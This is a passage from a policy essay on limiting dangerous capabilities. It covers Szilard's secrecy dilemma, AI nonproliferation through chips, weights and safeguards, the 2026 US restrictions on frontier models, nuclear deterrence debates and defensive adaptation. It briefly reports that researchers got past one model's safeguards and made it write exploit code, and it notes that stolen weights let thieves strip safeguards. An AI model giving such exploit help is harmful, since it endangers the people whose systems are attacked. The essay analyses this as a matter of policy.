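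The earlier model gives a rough estimate of how much a delay could reduce the risk. With 180,000 holders and a total risk of 1.8% a year, the chance of disaster before a complete defence arrives is about 30% if the defence comes 20 years after the weapon. Delaying the weapon by 15 years shortens the gap to five years and cuts the chance to about 9%. Keeping the weapon to 1,800 people for the full 20 years would cut it to about 0.4%, but only if almost nothing leaked.

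Some of Bostrom's advice to scientists and funders is easy to accept. He told them not to work on biological weapons, or on forms of geoengineering that would let one person drastically alter the climate. He also told them to support better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better detection of secret weapons programmes. Enabling technologies such as DNA synthesis are harder to judge, since they speed up the development of both vaccines and pathogens. He compared inventions to balls joined by elastic bands, so that pulling out one drags others along. Favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones also helps little when protection is far harder to develop than the weapon, because the gap between them may last for centuries.

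### Szilard's dilemma

Anyone who wants to slow a dangerous line of research usually has to persuade other researchers that it is dangerous. Szilard faced this problem in Bostrom's story and also in real life, when he tried to stop physicists from publishing work on nuclear chain reactions. Any explanation good enough to persuade them also told them that a bomb might be possible.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, including Katja Grace's study of Szilard. Grace found that his secrecy campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best, though it probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their research. A warning can also give a dangerous idea to the people best able to develop it. After Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt, the United States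 eventually responded by building the bomb as fast as it could.

Once the project began, even military secrecy did little to delay rivals. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the Americans used theirs. Soviet spies helped, but Bostrom noted that the Soviet programme would have succeeded within another year or two without them. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviewed, concluded that AI developers shouldn't put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. He argued that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for that research.

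The dilemma is less severe when officials restrict materials or equipment. An inspector can count kilograms of uranium without teaching anyone how to design a bomb, and a DNA company can reject an order without telling the customer which part of the sequence is dangerous. Officials can also hide the reason for a rule by making it broader than necessary, but this inconveniences more people with legitimate uses. Somebody still has to write the list of forbidden sequences or dangerous model capabilities, which is itself sensitive. If the list stays secret, outsiders can't easily check whether officials are applying it sensibly.

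### Nonproliferation for AI

The best-known plan for applying these ideas to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It proposes deterring rival states from seizing a decisive lead in AI, making the United States more competitive, and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors such as terrorists. Hatz listed the main tools for the last of these, nonproliferation, as compute security, the protection of model weights and technical measures against misuse.

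Each tool blocks a different route to a dangerous model. A terrorist group could try to train one itself, which takes a great many advanced chips. Compute security means controlling who gets those chips, much as governments control plutonium and enriched uranium. The group could instead steal a finished model by copying its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Information security is meant to stop hackers and disloyal employees from doing this. Or the group could open an ordinary account and ask the model for help with an attack. AI safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering its answers, are meant to keep it from giving that help.

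The three measures depend on one another. Strong safeguards on a hosted model are not much use if a thief can copy the weights and remove the safeguards, although the thief would still need enough chips to run the model. Chips are a less natural bottleneck than uranium. Hospitals, banks and film studios can all use AI chips but have no use for weapons-grade uranium, so tight controls on chips would affect many more legitimate buyers. But Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warned in *The Next Mythos Moments* that once chips have left the country, policymakers may have no remedy if they regret the sale.

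Hatz also reported the political objection that a system run by a club of technologically advanced states would deepen inequality between countries. States outside the club would have less reason to cooperate, and the system needs their cooperation if they host data centres or could supply chips to the people it is meant to exclude.

### When a restriction is justified

Anderljung and Hazell divided misuse into three stages. Someone gains access to a harmful capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces the consequences. To limit fake pornographic images, for instance, a developer can stop its model from producing them, a social network can remove them, and a court can punish the person who made them. Anderljung and Hazell preferred the later measures where they are good enough, because early restrictions tend to block more legitimate use. A model that refuses to write anything about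 violence, for example, blocks crime novels as well as threats.

They argued that restricting a capability is most justified when some or all of three conditions hold: the potential harm is especially large, other measures don't work well enough alone, and it is possible to target the restriction so that legitimate users lose little. A simple inequality, which isn't theirs, shows how the conditions fit together. A restriction is worthwhile if

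*r*(1 − *e*)*H* > *cB*

where *H* is the expected harm from misuse, *e* is the share of it that other measures prevent, *r* is the share of the remaining harm that the restriction prevents, *B* is the benefit from legitimate use and *c* is the share of that benefit the restriction destroys.

Suppose misuse would cause 100 units of harm, other measures prevent 90% of it, and a restriction would prevent half of the rest, or 5 units. If legitimate use is worth 200 units, the restriction is justified if it blocks 2% of that use, a loss of 4 units, but not if it blocks 10%, a loss of 20. If other measures prevented only half the harm, the restriction would prevent 25 units and be justified even if it blocked 10% of legitimate use. The share of remaining harm that a restriction prevents, *r*, is close to zero when attackers can get the same capability elsewhere. The restriction then achieves almost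 nothing, however great the harm.

### American controls on AI models in 2026

The United States began to restrict access to its most capable AI models in 2026. In April the company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional cybersecurity skills, and gave it only to selected organisations. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recounted that some companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. But firms such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them. Restricting access gives defenders time to make such repairs, and in this case a few weeks may have been enough.

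On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". He also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and could choose those partners together with officials. Nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licensing requirement.

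Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then got round Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

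The government let Mythos 5 return on 26 June to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work.

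Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before it came out, and on 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a wide release, and the government cleared one in July.

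In August officials completed the framework but didn't publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, which companies run themselves, and leaves out open ones. That is a large exception for a policy meant to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

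The technology policy analyst Adam Conner called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in Lawfare. He had argued the point at length in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote that no single step created a licensing regime, but officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, other companies are unlikely to treat a request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June, so the view is found on both sides of American politics.

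"Licensing" is an almost literal description of the order against Anthropic. Khawam noted that the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person. The Harvard Law Review observed that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" a model when it answers a foreigner's question. For the rest of the system, the word may even imply too much protection for companies, because a normal licensing law would give them published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

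### Are the decisions arbitrary?

Critics made this charge most forcefully about Fable 5. The think tank R Street pointed out that the same technique worked on other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But if it is right, *r* in the inequality was close to zero for this technique, while the order cut off every legitimate user for 19 days.

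The decision also went through little formal process. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later said no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, so it was easy to suspect that the decision was motivated by a grudge. The Center for American Progress worried that under secret rules a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's model while approving a competitor's.

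Defending the government's action, its former AI adviser David Sacks said a credible partner had shown officials a serious failure in Fable's safeguards. He said they asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. Lawfare reported that Sacks described the failure as making a cyber weapon operable. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source told Axios that officials intervened over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability, and that they would treat any model of that calibre the same way (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

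The treatment of OpenAI weakens the suspicion that officials were merely punishing Anthropic. The reply about Fable is less convincing, because it depends on how serious the failure was, and the public evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Still, officials had some reason to be cautious. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, so a small hole in its safeguards might have led to a larger one, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a broad bypass. Anthropic answered that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a new model. Both points are reasonable, so it would have helped to decide beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall.

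Anthropic and Conner both accepted that the government should sometimes be able to block or restrict a model, but they wanted Congress to set the rules. The remaining disagreement is largely about secrecy. Publishing the details of a hacking test could help attackers, which is the same dilemma Szilard faced. The news site Semafor suggested a less sinister explanation for the secrecy, that methods for testing these models are so immature that officials don't yet have much to hide. Officials could keep the tests secret and still publish the rules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) noted that export rules for encryption long used published thresholds, such as key length, so companies knew their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A threshold for AI would be harder to write because hacking skill isn't a single number, but even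 a rough public one would let companies and courts check whether officials were treating similar models alike.

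## The case for distributing power

In October 1886 the anarchist newspaper editor Albert Parsons praised dynamite before a Chicago court that was about to sentence him to death. That May, workers had met in the city's Haymarket during a campaign for the eight-hour day, in which 350,000 people went on strike, according to *The Haymarket Riot*. Police ordered the crowd to leave, and somebody threw a bomb that killed several officers. Parsons said in *Address of Albert R. Parsons* that he had never owned or used dynamite, but he believed it would set working people free.

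His argument started with prices. The militia carried Winchester rifles, which cost $18 each, and the unions couldn't afford to match them. He had heard that anybody could make a dynamite bomb for six cents, so 300 bombs would cost as much as one rifle. Gunpowder, he said, had once let ordinary people shoot armoured knights from a safe distance, and now dynamite "is the diffusion of power". He thought police, soldiers and hired guards would be useless against people who carried it. He even expected it to end war, because attacking anybody would become too dangerous.

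Restricting weapons still leaves them in someone's hands, and Parsons was complaining about the people who already had them. A militia regiment had spent Thanksgiving practising how to clear four streets of rioters at once. The Pinkerton detective agency was offering employers spies to place among their workers. A railway president had recommended giving strikers "a rifle diet". It is easy to see why Parsons, in his position, thought it was pointless to talk about rights without the power to enforce them.

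Hobbes started from nearly the same premise, that almost anyone can kill anyone, but concluded that people would attack each other out of fear. Parsons concluded that they would leave each other alone. Which of them is right depends a good deal on the weapon. Frightened people will strike first if doing so removes the danger, but waiting is safer if the victim or the victim's friends can still hit back.

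### Cheap weapons and costly ones

George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945) that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. Workshops almost anywhere could make a musket, which helped the American and French revolutions to succeed. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and Tibetans could at least fight for their independence.

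In 1945 Orwell thought military power had been concentrating in fewer states for decades. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three still could. He expected the atomic bomb to make this worse because building one took an enormous industrial effort. Two or three super-states would tacitly agree never to use it on each other, and would only threaten people who couldn't retaliate. The result might be an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

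The best argument for distributing power is that it keeps peaceful change possible. When rulers depend on many other people's money, skills and cooperation, those people can force a change of policy or government without a war. A ruler who needs nobody can ignore them. An empire under such a ruler would be calm, but it could not change peacefully, and his mistakes would last as long as he did.

Orwell admitted that his rule had exceptions, and he said that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". His forecast was half wrong. The superpowers avoided fighting each other directly, as he expected, but within 30 years most colonies had become independent, and guerrillas in Vietnam had outlasted a nuclear power. He was also unsure whether the rule would hold for a cheap atomic bomb. If the bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle, he wrote, it might have ended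 the police state or plunged the world back into barbarism.

### Buterin's argument for forced diffusion

Weapons are only one source of power. Another is economies of scale, which are advantages that grow with size, as when a large company can afford research that its smaller rivals can't. In the past, big organisations also became clumsy, and their ideas spread as rivals copied them and staff left. In *Balance of Power* (December 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that these checks on concentrated power had weakened relative to the advantages of size.

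A small difference in growth rates can compound into a large difference in size. Suppose one company is twice as big as its rival, and its size lets it grow by 10% a year while the rival grows by 8%. After 50 years it will be about five times as big as the rival. If the rival could gain the other two percentage points each year by copying the larger company, the ratio would stay at two to one. Diffusion can therefore prevent domination without making everyone equal, as long as it is fast enough to offset the leader's growth advantage.

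Buterin also argued that the ability to use a product now spreads much faster than control of it. Billions of people can use a phone or an online service that only its maker can inspect, alter or switch off. Most of them could lose the service tomorrow and have no say, so counting users would overstate how widely power has spread.

Buterin's remedy was to mandate the spread of technology. Governments already do a little of this, for example by requiring phones to share a standard charging port or forbidding contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A stronger policy might require companies to let rival services connect to theirs. Buterin didn't think spreading technology would be safe on its own, so he paired it with d/acc, his programme of speeding up defensive technology that is open to everyone.

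Somebody has to enforce the mandate, and a government able to make the world's largest companies share their technology is itself very powerful and may use that power to favour its friends. This objection seems weaker for rules that courts can apply to everyone, such as a common standard, than for rules that let officials decide case by case who must share what. Forced sharing can also reduce the reward for inventing something. Neither problem defeats the proposal, but both suggest that much depends on how the mandate is designed.

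### Open-weight AI

Advocates of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify, make a similar argument. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), which Mozilla organised, warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

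Open weights let people control a model, in Buterin's sense, as well as use it. The customers who lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19 days would have kept a model they had downloaded, but a terrorist who had downloaded it would have kept it too. Because a very large model takes a lot of computing power to run, publishing its weights gives more power to a university than to a person with a laptop.

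Zuckerberg argued that misuse can be contained if everybody has similar models, because governments and large institutions will have far more computing power than criminals and can hold them in check. This is plausible for fraud or spam, where a defender who stops most attempts has done well, but much less convincing for a pathogen, where one successful attack may be disastrous. It is also an odd argument for distributing power, because it relies on big institutions staying much stronger than everyone else. In a 2025 letter about superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

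### Waltz's case for more nuclear states

Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence on whether holders of terrible weapons restrain each other. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) argued that a gradual spread to more countries would be better than no spread. A government can sensibly start a conventional war if it will probably win. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, it has to be almost sure of destroying every warhead, because the one or two it misses could do more damage than victory would be worth. In 1962 American air commanders would promise only that a strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

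On this view the possibility of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, so a small country doesn't need a large arsenal. Waltz imagined a country with ten real weapons and ten dummies, whose enemies could never be certain of finding them all. Such a country would also have less reason to seize territory as a buffer, which removes a common cause of war.

Waltz's critics feared that new nuclear states would have reckless rulers. He replied that rulers don't have to be especially rational, as long as they care about what they could lose. Idi Amin slaughtered people inside Uganda but stopped provoking Britain once it looked as though British troops might come. More than a quarter of Syrians lived in three cities, so a Syrian ruler would have little of the country left to govern if those cities were destroyed.

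Waltz defended a fairly limited spread of nuclear weapons. He expected perhaps 10, 12 or 18 nuclear states eventually, and he opposed rapid spread because governments need time to learn to live with the weapons. He also thought two great powers were safer than several, since each knows who threatens it and needn't guess which side a third power will join. He could welcome a few new nuclear states partly because he expected the United States and the Soviet Union to remain far stronger than any of them. His argument therefore gives little support to arming thousands of groups.

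### Sagan's reply

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), written as a debate with Waltz, Scott Sagan agreed that every state has an interest in avoiding nuclear war, but he doubted that states reliably act on their interests, because the military organisations that look after the weapons have their own routines, budgets and rivalries. He therefore expected some new nuclear states to attack a rival that was still building its first weapons, leave their own weapons vulnerable to a surprise attack, or fail to prevent accidents.

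The United States has strong civilian control of its forces, but its history still gave him evidence on all three. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured starting a war with the Soviet Union before it had many hydrogen bombs. President Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok ruined and its people starving. The navy's leaders were reluctant to build missile submarines, which later became the safest part of the arsenal, because they feared losing money for ordinary ships.

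The near-accidents are more disturbing. During the Cuban missile crisis, the air force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because the launch was already scheduled. Apparently nobody had considered how this might look to Soviet intelligence. A few days later, an operator loaded a training tape into a radar system, and officers in the control room believed that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa until there was no explosion and they realised the mistake.

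Sagan expected newer nuclear states to have more trouble because poor countries can afford fewer safety devices and secret programmes get less outside scrutiny. United Nations inspectors who studied an Iraqi bomb design thought it might go off if it fell from a desk. India and Pakistan share a border, so they have only minutes to check a warning of attack. The United States and the Soviet Union had hours when bombers were the main threat.

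More than 20 years later, no state has suffered an accidental nuclear detonation. India and Pakistan fought limited wars in 1999 and 2025 without using nuclear weapons. Both facts count in Waltz's favour. The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate an unfair fight, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. That is a little unfair to Waltz, who would also count the conventional wars that never happened as evidence for his view.

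The nuclear record is too short to settle much. Nuclear-armed states have held their weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years. If each state had a one in 1,000 chance per year of firing a weapon by accident or without authority, there would still be about a 60% chance of no such firing in those 500 combined years. Nine governments might tolerate that risk for a long time, but a thousand holders with the same risk would average about one such firing a year.

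### What deterrence needs

Deterrence by retaliation works only if the victim can identify the attacker, the attacker has something to lose, the victim's side can still strike back, and everyone who holds the weapons keeps them under reliable control. Each condition becomes harder to meet as more people hold such weapons.

Take identification. Waltz thought that no government would risk an anonymous nuclear attack, because it couldn't be sure of staying anonymous. With nine suspects this is reasonable, since satellites, spies and the debris might all point to one of them. With thousands of suspects, some unknown to any intelligence agency, the victim may have no idea. It may also punish the wrong holder, which does more damage to deterrence than one might expect. The earlier condition for a threat to work was *p* × *s* > *b*. If innocent holders also get punished, with probability *w*, it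 becomes

(*p* − *w*) × *s* > *b*

because a person gains from restraint only as far as restraint makes punishment less likely. Suppose an attack is worth 20 to someone and retaliation would cost him 100. A 30% chance of retaliation deters him if innocent people are safe, since 30 is more than 20. If he faces a 15% chance of being hit anyway, restraint saves him only 15, and he attacks.

Waltz was more hopeful about the risk of false blame, which he thought would make states cautious. A nuclear-armed Libya, he said, would have to be careful even in its speeches, because another country might use someone else's anonymous attack as an excuse to destroy it. This gives a well-known state a reason to seem harmless, but it doesn't restrain an actor nobody has heard of. A troublemaker could also exploit false blame to get two of his enemies to destroy each other.

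Having something to lose is the condition for deterrence that rulers meet best, since they have cities, armies, palaces and usually heirs. A small group may have none of these, and the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual wouldn't be deterred even if they did. If one person in a million can't be deterred, a random group of nine almost certainly won't include such a person, while a million holders of the technology would include one on average. Rulers aren't picked at random, and some have been appalling, but staying in power for years tends to require wanting to stay alive.

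A state can also protect its ability to retaliate more easily than a person can. It can put missiles in submarines or move them around a large country. A person with a bomb in his flat can be shot in his sleep, which gives his enemies a reason to strike first, as Hobbes predicted. He might rig the bomb to explode if he dies, but then a fatal heart attack would also set it off and destroy the neighbourhood. Retaliation makes even less sense with a contagious pathogen, which he can't aim at the attacker and which may kill his own family.

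With more holders, control becomes less reliable because there are more chances for something to go wrong. Sagan recommended that nuclear states keep small arsenals and store the warheads' parts away from the missiles. This makes accidents less likely, but it could also make the weapons slower to use and tempt an enemy to attack first. Most private holders would have to manage that trade-off alone, without the trained staff that governments have.

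Finally, more holders means more relationships to keep peaceful. The number of pairs among *n* holders is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so two holders make one pair, nine make 36, and a thousand make 499,500. The table assumes that each pair has a one in 10,000 chance per year of deterrence failing, and that each holder has a one in 1,000 chance per year of an accidental or unauthorised attack.

| Holders | Pairs | Average time between failures of deterrence | Chance of an accidental or unauthorised attack in a year |
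|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 years | 0.2% |
| 9 | 36 | about 280 years | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about a week | 63% |

The pair count exaggerates the danger, because most holders have no quarrel with each other. Britain and France are one of today's 36 pairs, and few people worry about war between them. If each of the thousand holders had only three serious enemies, there would be 1,500 dangerous pairs, and deterrence would fail about once every seven years instead of once a week. That is still intolerable if each failure destroys a city. Quarrels can also spread when an ally joins in or a victim blames the wrong party. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, warned that even a world of several regional nuclear rivalries could be harder to manage than the Cold War.

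A thousand holders could reduce the number of pairs of holders by forming alliances that discipline their own members. If these worked well, each alliance would control its members' weapons and act as a single holder, much like a state, and most of the distribution of power would be lost.

### Votes, wealth and weapons

None of this counts against spreading wealth, votes or useful tools. In an electorate of a million, each person has a millionth of the vote, so a fanatic's ballot achieves nothing unless a great many others agree with him, and every added voter reduces his share. Weapons that let one person destroy a city are different, because each holder remains just as able to destroy it however many others have them. The city's safety therefore depends on the most dangerous holder, rather than on what most people want.

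Orwell's rifles fall between the two. One man with a rifle can murder several people, but he can't overthrow a government without thousands of others who are willing to take the same risk, so a successful uprising usually needs a lot of popular support. This may be why cheap rifles could help democracy in a way that cheap atomic bombs probably wouldn't, since one person with a bomb could kill a million people without anyone's support.

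Someone can therefore agree with Bostrom about home-made pathogens and still want to break up monopolies, widen the vote and let everyone have good software. They should also be suspicious when a company or government uses the danger of plague to justify keeping an ordinary business tool to itself. And an enthusiast for open technology can't defend publishing a pathogen's recipe by citing the benefits of the printing press.

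Parsons would have objected that votes and money are worthless to people who can't defend them by force. He had some evidence, since employers could call on armed men and the unions mostly couldn't. But working people also had power because employers needed their labour, so 350,000 of them could threaten the economy by staying at home. A strike, like a vote, works only when many people join in, which limits what a few fanatics can do with it. Strikes lose their power if machines can replace the strikers, so a society that expects this has a strong reason to spread ownership and political rights beforehand.

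The line between tools and weapons is hardest to draw for general-purpose technologies such as AI models. The argument for open release still largely holds if developers can remove a model's dangerous skills without ruining the useful ones. Otherwise, the general case for distributing power isn't enough to settle whether wide ownership is worth the added risk.

A society can also distribute power over a single weapon by requiring several people to agree before anyone can use it. Suppose nine officials each have an independent 1% chance of wanting to misuse a weapon in a given year. If each has his own weapon, the chance that at least one will want to misuse it is about 9%. If they share one weapon that needs the consent of any five, the chance that enough of them will want to misuse it falls to about one in 80 million. The real chance would be much higher, because officials in the same government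 tend to share loyalties and obey the same leader. They may also fail to agree in an emergency when the weapon is needed. Still, this arrangement protects against both a lone madman and a lone tyrant, whereas Parsons's six-cent bomb could not.

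## The case for defence and adaptation

Restriction and distribution both concern who should hold a dangerous capability. A third strategy is to reduce the harm it can do, whoever holds it. In Sotos's model, a defence that stops 99 of every 100 attacks lengthens survival as much as disarming 99 of every 100 holders. The defence wouldn't require anyone to vet or even identify the holders, and it would also work against people who don't fear punishment.

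Supporters of this strategy think it is realistic as well as attractive. Secrets leak, prices fall, and a restriction that depends on one bottleneck fails once somebody finds a way round it. If a biological weapon is going to become widely available anyway, ten years of work on vaccines will probably do more good than ten years of trying to keep the production method secret. Many defences are also worth having even if no attack ever comes. For example, a city that filters its indoor air to stop engineered viruses will have less flu.

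### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin named his programme d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), in reply to e/acc, or effective accelerationism, whose followers want to speed up technology in general. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential, as in Bostrom's differential technological development. Buterin wanted people to build faster, but to choose technologies that are better at protecting than at destroying.

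He sorted defensive technologies into four domains. One is physical infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break. He thought people underrate this, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from disrupted supplies rather than from blast and radiation. Another is protection against disease. The other two are digital, and he separated them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence protects against attacks where nearly everyone agrees, such as theft from somebody's account. People often disagree about who is to blame for misinformation, so he put tools such as Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add context to misleading posts, under info defence.

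Whether a technology is defensive is often hard to say. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) pointed out that many nuclear states describe their weapons as defensive, and that a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though this doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. It also matters who has a defence, as well as what it does, because a defence can encourage its holder to attack. A government with a secret vaccine could protect its own soldiers and then release the disease, and a country that could shoot down every missile would no longer need to fear retaliation.

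This is one good reason to make defences open, since nobody gains an advantage from a vaccine that everybody can make. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) relied more on the argument that those in charge of protection may themselves be the source of the danger. He cited Covid, where research funded by several major governments may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash. He wanted vaccines whose designs outsiders can check and whose production doesn't depend on one company or country.

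Openness also lets attackers study the defence, which matters more for some defences than for others. An air filter works just as well if the attacker owns one. But if a DNA company published the exact rules it uses to screen orders, a criminal could test an order against them before placing it.

Buterin's political argument is that people can live safely without a strong central power only when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expected a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest, which is roughly Hobbes's account. Switzerland can leave so much to its cantons and referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. The highland peoples of Zomia, in Southeast Asia, stayed outside the reach of states for similar reasons, whereas the open Eurasian steppe gave free government no such protection. Technology might give everyone the kind of protection that mountains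 provide.

The examples are suggestive, but Afghanistan is mountainous too, and its mountains have sheltered warlords as well as villagers. Easy defence probably makes decentralized government possible without making it likely. It can also protect a local tyrant from outsiders who would remove him.

Buterin thought the best criticism of his first essay came from people who expected superintelligent AI within about six years, too soon to build all these defences. His answer included holding users, and sometimes the companies that develop or offer AI, liable for the damage it causes. If that wasn't enough, he favoured being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, so even d/acc includes restriction as a fallback. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies renewed their permission each week. The bodies could renew it only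 for every chip at once, a rule meant to stop officials from favouring their friends.

### Following one attack through the chain

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) offered a way to work out which defensive inventions a particular danger calls for. They divided the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact.

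Restriction acts on the first two steps. Adaptation means reducing the damage from a capability that already exists and has spread, so it acts on the other three. Avoidance makes harmful use more difficult or less attractive, defence lowers the chance that such use succeeds, and remedy limits the damage if it does.

Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent message tailored to one person. Suppose a company publicly releases a model that writes well. A criminal uses it to write to the employees of an arms manufacturer, and one of them is deceived and gives him access to the company's files. He sells the designs to a foreign government, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people later die as a result.

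The AI company could try to prevent this by making its model unable to write a convincing email, but such a model would not be much use to honest people. The arms manufacturer has more precise options. It can keep its employees' names and addresses off the internet, so that the criminal doesn't know whom to write to. If he finds out, trained staff and software that flags suspicious messages may catch the attempt. The manufacturer can also let very few people open the designs and require each of them to get a colleague's approval, so that the criminal gains little by fooling one employee.

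Even after a theft, the company can limit the damage if it has planted false designs among the real ones, because the buyer won't know which to trust. Its government can also discourage engineers from going to work for the foreign state, because documents are often hard to use without the unwritten knowledge of the people who produced them.

These measures multiply. If criminals make *a* attempts a year, a share *q* of them succeed and each success does damage *D*, the expected loss is

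*a* × *q* × *D*

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $2 million, for an expected loss of $20 million a year. Avoidance halves the attempts to 50, defence lowers the success rate to 2%, and remedy halves the cost of a success to $1 million. The expected loss falls by 95% to $1 million, although no single measure cuts it by more than 80%. Real measures will usually do somewhat worse together, since a criminal clever enough to get past the filter is also more likely to recognise a fake design.

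Punishment counts as avoidance because the threat of prison works before the crime. Bernardi and colleagues noted that strategists distinguish deterring people by threatening to punish them from deterring them by making success unlikely. The apocalyptic residual ignores threats of punishment, but even someone who is happy to die may not bother with an attack he expects to fail.

People seldom adapt this well without planning. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped make British roads safer for pedestrians, and societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely known. Bernardi and colleagues recommended a continual cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. They used "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep doing this.

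### Toner's adaptation buffer

A society that needs decades to adapt may be in trouble if a dangerous capability spreads in two years. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) built a strategy around the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she called the adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

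Toner distinguished between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford it. But once a model has a given capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

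People who worry about terrorists are concerned with a fixed level of capability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack a power grid. Toner asked readers to imagine nuclear technology improving in the same way, so that a bomb needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

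Toner therefore rejected indefinite nonproliferation but accepted limited delays, such as keeping new frontier models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. A delay extends the buffer, and better forecasting lets defenders start preparing before the capability exists. For instance, AI companies run trials to see how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon. She thought models were already close enough to helping novices make known pathogens that preparations should begin.

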